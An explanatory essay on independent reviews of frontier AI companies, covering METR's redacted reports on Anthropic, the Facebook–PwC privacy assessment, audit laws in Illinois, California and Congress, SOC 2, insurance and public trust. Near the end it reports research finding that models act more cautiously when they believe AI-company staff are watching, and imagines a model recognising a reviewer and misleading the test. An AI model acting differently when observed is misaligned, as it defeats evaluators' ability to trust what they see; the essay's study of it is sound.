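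Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

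The safety argument for the redactions is serious, since a rival could copy a method that had doubled Anthropic's pace. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to make the same redactions, and it decided what to remove. Outsiders can't tell which passages it would have published if it had no competitors.

The redactions substantially limit what readers can check. As thezvi complains, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so the public knows METR's conclusion about them but cannot examine the reasoning. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. METR said that the public must rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

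Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had explained six weeks earlier why this is a problem, giving her own views rather than METR's. She argues that outside scientists generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but as far as possible should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outsiders can tell which of them are competent, and a company will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

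Cotra admits that METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack fell a little short of this standard, because METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as she can, which isn't true of the November report.

She also doubts that outsiders should concentrate on verification yet, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. This is a strong objection to treating an adequacy review as a seal of approval. It has less force against compliance reviews, at least for promises with dates and named officers. Companies would also have weaker grounds for redacting evidence of whether they kept these promises, because a rival learns nothing useful from the date Norvik's safety officer signed a form.

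When evidence is too sensitive to publish, a second evaluator could read the full report and say publicly whether it agrees with the findings. The public would then rely on two judgements instead of one, though the risk of leaks would be slightly greater.

### Facebook's clean assessment

A public, independent and favourable report can still mislead people who misunderstand its scope. In 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled charges that Facebook had deceived its users about privacy. The settlement order required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years for 20 years. The assessor had to certify whether the privacy controls were working well enough to provide "reasonable assurance" that users' information was protected.

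The accounting firm PwC assessed the controls for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that they were working well enough. In December 2015, during that period, The Guardian reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data harvested from Facebook users without their knowledge. Facebook later estimated that the harvesting had affected up to 87 million people.

PwC's conclusion was narrower than many readers would have assumed, because PwC judged the controls against a privacy programme that Facebook's management had described in a written assertion. A control can work as described while an outside developer passes on data obtained through Facebook's platform. The public version of the assessment is heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether PwC knew about Cambridge Analytica, tested the relevant controls too lightly, or considered the matter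 outside its scope.

In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated the 2012 order. The allegations included sharing data about users' friends with some developers until at least June 2018, years after Facebook had said it would stop. PwC therefore found the controls effective for a period that overlaps with conduct the FTC later alleged was unlawful. The new order requires assessors to gather facts, take samples and run tests themselves, and forbids them to rely primarily on what Facebook's management tells them.

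Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging one part of a system and applying the result to the whole. Readers could easily make this mistake with Anthropic's promised compliance review, because it will cover only the policy's main procedural commitments. After a clean review, a headline calling Anthropic "independently verified as safe" would be wrong even if the reviewer had done everything correctly. The reviewer could make the error less likely by listing the questions left unanswered on the report's first page.

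### When a conclusion expires

AI companies constantly change their models, software and products, and users change how they use these systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They want assessments to be kept up to date.

A review can be out of date by the time it is published. On 5 November 2026, METR published its conclusion about Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 113 days earlier. A careful reader would not apply that conclusion to anything Anthropic had built since, but someone who saw only "METR agrees risk is low" might.

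Within days, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, and it was hard to tell how METR's other November report applied to it. The blogger Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, explains that METR's estimate of the acceleration was for a different model that Anthropic used internally. METR had tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, but that version was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Zvi considers the two models reasonably close in ability. Still, a customer would have needed to know all this to tell whether the estimate applied to the product on sale.

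A review's dates help readers judge what it covers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside four companies, gives an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March, so readers can see that it does not cover a model from April. But they can't tell from the dates alone whether anything important has changed since then.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding automatically lose its status when a key assumption no longer holds. Some existing documents come close to this. According to METR, for example, Anthropic claimed in its pilot sabotage report that the conclusion would also apply to future models within a specified scope. Readers can use such a clause to see which later models the argument covers and to infer when a new argument is needed.

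In its May review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, METR said it would publish a further update if Anthropic's public report included changes that materially affected METR's opinions. This commitment covers only changes to the document under review, so a change to the models or safeguards would need a separate condition.

At Norvik, some findings would stay true for longer than others. If the safety officer signed a test result on 3 March, that will always be true. The finding that every product has a working filter could become false as soon as Norvik launches another product. If, to use an invented figure, there were a 3% chance each week of a change that made the finding false, the chance that it still held after 26 weeks would be about 45%. Even a small weekly risk can therefore leave an annual report out of date before the next one is published.

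Expiry conditions don't cover findings that were wrong from the start. Anthropic, for example, had to correct its February Risk Report because it had overlooked the contractor platforms. A reviewer therefore also needs a way to publish corrections and notify everyone who received the original.

Brundage and colleagues propose combining three kinds of checking to keep conclusions current. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as governance and safety culture, in depth at regular intervals. A major release or serious incident would trigger an extra review. Automated tools would continuously monitor what changes quickly, such as software settings. At Norvik, a tool that sent a test question to every product once an hour could have exposed the March outage on the first day.

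Continuous monitoring also has limits. Norvik could give the test account special treatment, or launch a product without connecting it to the tool. An automated check can't show whether the safety officer read the test results before signing them. And if every small software update cancelled the whole report, readers would soon learn to ignore the cancellations.

Letting each finding expire separately would be better. The contract could require Norvik to tell the reviewer within a week if a condition listed in the report changes. The reviewer would then mark the finding on a public page as current, expired or under review. Norvik should not control that page, because it would be tempted to call changes minor.

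## Whether regulators, customers and the public rely on the reports

Many politicians and businesses have called for independent reviews of AI companies, but hardly anyone has had a chance to rely on a compliance review because no completed one is publicly known. The most useful evidence comes from laws that specify what will happen to future reports, and from similar reports that officials and customers already receive.

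### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it requires a large AI developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that ignores its framework therefore breaks the law, but SB 53 does not provide for inspections. Illinois requires independent audits, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York, whose RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, do not.

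| Instrument | Outside check | Who receives the result | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force) | None | Nobody | The company must follow its own framework, audited or not |
| RAISE Act, New York (January 2027) | None | Nobody | There is no audit to weigh |
| SB 315, Illinois (audits from January 2028) | Yearly compliance audit | The company, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to two state offices | The Attorney General can sue over a breach, whatever the audit found |
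| SB 813, California (criteria by January 2028) | Voluntary audits by organisations the state recognises | Not specified | An audit can count as evidence in a lawsuit over harm |
| AB 1405, California (registry by January 2029) | None, but auditors must register | The audited company | The state can strike off an auditor |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, European Union (voluntary) | Outside model evaluations in some cases | The European AI Office receives frameworks and model reports | Following the code helps a company show that it meets the AI Act |
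| White House accord (voluntary) | An outside auditor or evaluator | A committee of the company's board oversees the findings | None |
| FRONTIER Act, US Congress (not yet law) | Yearly compliance audit, plus adequacy reviews of the largest companies | The company and federal officials | Findings could support penalties |

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Its engrossed text, which predates the signed act, requires the auditor to check whether a developer has met its statutory duty to follow its own framework. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the signed act similarly, as requiring an audit of compliance and an assessment of internal controls.

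A company with a weak framework could still pass the audit, which doesn't assess whether the framework is adequate. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten topics, such as setting thresholds and securing model weights, but the text doesn't specify how good the approach must be.

The company receives the audit report first. Within 30 days, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The text requires both offices to review reports of critical safety incidents, but not audits. Officials could therefore leave unread an audit that recorded a serious breach, and a journalist reading the public copy might be the first to notice. Even if officials ask for the report, the company can redact trade secrets and security details.

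The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company's failure to comply with its own framework counts as a violation. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. If an auditor had a 50% chance of finding a breach by Norvik, an invented company, and the Attorney General sued over every breach found, the expected fine for a first violation would be at most $500,000. Delaying a product launch could easily cost more than that, so most of the deterrence would have to come from bad publicity and lost customers.

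The engrossed text also limits the evidence available to the auditor. It grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit but doesn't mention interviews. Its whistleblower section protects employees who take concerns to the state, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but not those who go to the auditor, although other laws might protect them. The report must include the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, but it doesn't have to include what the company refused to show.

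California took a different route with two laws enacted in September 2026. One of them, SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations". No company has to hire one. A recognised organisation must report to the state every year on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence, but it does not have to report what it found at particular companies.

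SB 813 matters most in lawsuits over harm from an AI system, where an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A clean audit might help Norvik argue that it had taken reasonable care, though the injured person could answer that the auditor never looked at the product that caused the harm. Judges and lawyers would therefore have a reason to read the report closely, and companies to commission one.

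From January 2029, AB 1405 will allow only registered auditors to carry out the audits it covers, and the public can report an auditor's misconduct to the state. California officials will therefore learn a good deal about who audits AI companies. However, the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not by itself give officials access to the findings.

Under the state laws, compulsory audits would begin in 2028 at the earliest. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", which may be true of preparations. Virginia is further behind. It has ordered a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition advised lawmakers on several of these measures.

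Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to assess their own adherence to their safety frameworks at least once a year. They also agree to bring in outside evaluators for some models, with exceptions, such as when they cannot find qualified ones. The AI Office can question what a company submits, but it receives no independent opinion on whether the company followed its framework.

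The White House accord of September 2026 asks companies to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether their safeguards work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap. Two companies could both meet the accord with assessments of very different rigour, so a regulator who knew only that a company had met it would know very little about how well its safeguards had been tested.

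### A federal bill with two kinds of review

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would separate compliance from adequacy more clearly than any of the state laws. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, licensed organisations would assess whether a company's framework is adequate if followed properly, and an auditor would certify that the company follows it.

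Developers would need a compliance audit every year if, over three years, they had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The rules closely resemble those in Illinois, but the auditor would have a right of access to staff and systems as well as documents. The company would publish a redacted report. It would also have to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacted to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, so the federal regulator could see more than the public.

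Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a continuing adequacy review. At least every six months, the reviewer would report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, and would have to describe any significant limits on its access.

The bill gives these adequacy reviewers an unusual reason to be candid. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a reviewer's licence if models it had verified turned out not to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, unless the reviewer could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the company had failed to carry it out. A reviewer would therefore lose more by staying silent than by annoying its client. But it might also list every conceivable weakness to protect itself, which would make it hard for officials to find the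 warnings that mattered.

Penalties would be much heavier than in Illinois. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If Norvik promised a working biology filter in its framework and the filter was off for 21 days in March, the federal penalty could reach $21 million. In Illinois it would be at most $1 million if a court treated the outage as a single first violation. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Secretary might learn of such a risk from an audit, though incident reports or a government test could reveal it sooner.

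None of this is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to committee. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, who wrote the bill with Jay Obernolte, was rewriting it and might proceed without him. Her version would override only state laws that were less strict, and would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

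If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will still need a Republican president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Even if the bill became law in March 2027 with its present timetable, companies would have until March 2028 to hire their first compliance auditors, about two months after the Illinois requirement begins.

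A federal law could produce a clear case of one government relying on audits required by another. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes how Illinois can designate federal requirements that are at least substantially equivalent to its own. Under the engrossed text, a developer that met the designated requirements would count as complying with the Illinois act to that extent. A developer that chose this route but failed to meet the federal standard would violate state law.

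Other lawmakers do not want to depend on outside reviewers. Representative Josh Gottheimer says in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. On 10 November, he and a Republican colleague introduced a bill that would give the National Security Agency 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to examine powerful models before release. The company would generally have to implement the agency's recommendations before releasing the model.

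Gottheimer's objection is strong for model evaluations, because a tester without classified knowledge of weapons may not recognise a dangerous answer. It is less strong for compliance reviews, because an auditor can check whether Norvik's safety officer signed a form without a security clearance. A government could reasonably test the most dangerous abilities itself and leave compliance reviews to an auditor.

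### What happened to platform audits in the European Union

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audit to those under the EU's Digital Services Act. Since 2023, the act has required the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its legal duties and any commitments it has made under the act's codes of conduct, so part of the audit resembles a review of a company's own promises.

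The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". After either of the last two, the company has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not doing so and describe its alternative. The company then sends the audit report and its response to the European Commission and publishes them, with redactions if necessary. This gives the regulator a dated list of promised changes to check the following year. The engrossed Illinois text doesn't require such a list.

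The first audit reports came out in late 2024 and included both positive and negative findings. By then, the Commission had already opened formal cases against several of the audited companies, so the published audits cannot have prompted those cases. It opened one against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023, and others against TikTok and Meta in the first half of 2024. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in the 2023 case over its paid blue check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data.

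The Commission may still have learned something from the audits, and later reports could influence which companies it investigates. But it did not wait for auditors before acting, and a positive opinion does not protect a platform from a case. When the audited company has paid for the report, it seems right for a regulator to use it to decide where to look and what to ask, but to base any penalty on its own evidence.

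Illinois may find this harder to copy. The Commission can demand documents, inspect premises and fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. An Attorney General's office with few AI specialists would have more reason to rely on the auditor and would find it harder to tell when the auditor had missed something.

### What customers already accept

Businesses that buy software often ask the supplier for a SOC 2 report. An independent accounting firm writes it, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The report always covers security, and the supplier can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. For a Type 1 report, the firm assesses whether the supplier's controls were suitably designed as of a particular date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether the controls worked over a period, commonly six to twelve months.

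ISO 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To get a certificate, a company must show an outside body that it has policies, assigned responsibilities, a process for assessing AI risks, internal audits and a way to correct problems. The certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter checks each year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one.

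Buyers accept these reports mainly because they save work. A supplier with 500 business customers can't host 500 inspections, and most customers couldn't carry one out. Buyers' security staff already know what a SOC 2 report looks like and where to find the exceptions. A buyer who chose a careless supplier can also use the report to show that they followed normal practice, which may matter more to them than anything in it.

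The table shows how far each document would answer a customer's questions about Norvik.

| Question | SOC 2 Type 2 report | ISO 42001 certificate | Compliance review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Norvik control who could reach its model weights? | Yes, if the report covers that system | Partly | Yes, if the framework promises such controls |
| Does Norvik have a process for assessing AI risks? | Only in part | Yes | Yes, if the framework promises one |
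| Did the biology filter run in every product all year? | Only if Norvik listed it as a control | No | Yes |
| Did the board receive the test result within two weeks? | Probably not | No | Yes |

Norvik could narrow the gap by adding its framework's promises to the controls that its SOC 2 auditor tests, or by including the framework in its ISO 42001 management system. An auditor would then have a reason to check at least some of the promises. But a customer who saw only the certificate could not tell which promises the auditor had checked, or whether Norvik had kept them.

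Newer products add technical tests. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC, a company that sets standards for AI agents and helps to insure them. It pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification to the AIUC-1 standard and includes quarterly tests of AI agents. A buyer would learn more about how an agent behaves from this than from a yearly review of paperwork, but still wouldn't learn whether the developer of the underlying model had followed its safety framework.

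Most customers probably care more about whether a product is secure and accurate than about whether its developer follows its safety framework. A hospital that uses Norvik's model to summarise patient records wants to know whether the records will leak and whether the summaries are accurate. The hospital is affected no more than anyone else by whether Norvik told its board about a test of the model's biological weapons capabilities. Most of the people who would suffer from a catastrophe are not Norvik's customers, so customers may demand less assurance than the public needs.

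### Contracts, insurance and investors

A customer that truly relied on a compliance review would write it into the contract. The clause might require Norvik to send the full report within 30 days, and let the customer suspend the service if the reviewer found that the filter had failed. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations. This is a lawyer's advice, and it doesn't show how many contracts already contain such terms.

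Governments are also large customers. A proposed blueprint for federal AI law, hosted on OpenAI's website, includes third-party audits and a "procurement gate", which suggests that developers would have to pass certain checks before selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these requirements rely on methods and documents "that do not yet exist". The objection is fair for severe-risk evaluations, but a purchasing department could start sooner with a narrower requirement. For example, it could ask whether an outside reviewer had checked the supplier's commitments that have set dates, and read the list of exceptions.

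An insurer relies on a report when it changes the price or terms of a policy. Suppose that companies which keep their frameworks have a 2% chance each year of causing a $100 million claim, and companies which don't have a 6% chance. An insurer that is 70% sure Norvik complies should expect to pay

(0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 6%) × $100 million = $3.2 million

a year on average. A clean report from the strict reviewer in the earlier example, which raises the insurer's belief to about 94%, would reduce the expected cost to about $2.25 million. A clean report from the lenient reviewer would reduce it only to about $2.85 million.

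The strict report is therefore worth about $950,000 a year to the insurer and the lenient one about $350,000. If the review cost $2 million, a lower premium would cover nearly half the cost of a strict review and less of a lenient one. All of these inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that following the framework reduces claims. An insurer has no reason to offer a discount for keeping promises that don't affect the risk, so the framework's adequacy matters to insurers as much as the company's adherence to it.

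Insurers also need claims data to estimate these probabilities, and catastrophes are too rare to provide much. Customer databases leak often enough for insurers to learn which controls prevent leaks, but no one can learn in the same way how often a missing biology filter leads to an attack. Insurers may therefore find it easier to price security controls than most of the commitments in a safety framework.

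Anthropic's share prospectus shows that a safety framework can matter to investors even without a compliance review. In November 2026 the company told them that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which could affect how quickly it releases models and what safeguards it has to buy. Citing a clean review in a prospectus would go a step further by exposing the company to lawsuits from investors if the statement was misleading. Its lawyers would therefore have a strong reason to read the reviewer's exceptions before the company used the phrase "independently verified".

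### What the public might make of a review

The American public cares about AI, but an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring does not show whether voters would believe an auditor. In the poll, from the November 2026 elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, and many of the 56% may have been thinking about electricity bills, since voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

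Supporters of audits expect the public to benefit. According to an endorsement published by Capitol Releases, the FRONTIER Act's audits and disclosures will keep Congress, the courts and the American people informed. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check large companies' finances and stake their reputations on the result. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's accounts and collapsed after the fraud came out.

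Investors trusted Andersen's audits of Enron while the fraud was going on, and stopped only when Enron failed. Andersen's collapse punished the firm for a bad audit but did nothing for people who had already lost their savings. A catastrophic AI failure would do too much harm for the public to learn in this way which reviewers deserve its trust.

Several experts doubt that the public should trust embedded evaluators. They explained why to Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026, before Anthropic had settled the details of its scheme. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, worries that evaluators who have a desk at the company and join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the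 arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Their concern is reasonable, but reviewers can't interview engineers well without spending time with them. Chiodo himself says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Rotating the reviewers, or having someone who never visits the company write the conclusion, would reduce the problem while still letting reviewers work on site.

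Another doubt concerns the science of testing. In August 2026, the non-profit Transluce reported that advanced models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. The researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the identity they presented. The models tended to be more cautious and to reason for longer with staff of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says that newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person.

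A model's ability to recognise a test is mostly a problem for model evaluations, but it could also mislead a compliance reviewer who sends a dangerous biology question to each of Norvik's products. If the model recognised the reviewer and refused to answer, the reviewer might wrongly conclude that the filter was working. Checking the filter's log would show whether it was.

These doubts may or may not affect ordinary people's trust, and a survey's wording can easily determine the result. "Would you trust AI companies more if independent experts checked them?" leads people toward yes, partly because they have to imagine the review and most will probably imagine a good one.

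An experiment would reveal more. Each participant could read a short description of Norvik and then estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that the company kept its safety promises. The researchers would randomly divide the participants into four groups:

- one reads nothing about a review
- one reads that a lenient reviewer, chosen by Norvik, found no breaches
- one reads that a strict reviewer, assigned by somebody else, found no breaches
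- one reads that the strict reviewer found two serious breaches

If people knew how often each reviewer passed companies that had broken their promises, a clean report from the strict reviewer should make them much more confident that a company had kept its promises than one from the lenient reviewer. If both reports raised their confidence equally, people would be ignoring the quality of the review, and companies would gain no extra public trust by hiring the stricter reviewer.

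Such a study needn't be enormous. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups at the usual standard of significance, each group needs roughly

16 × (spread of answers)² ÷ (difference)²

participants. If answers typically vary by 25 points and the researchers want to detect a difference of 5 points, that is 400 people per group, or 1,600 in all. They could also give participants a small sum of real money and let them choose between Norvik's service and a slightly more expensive one from a competitor, since people sometimes report a level of trust that they would not act on.
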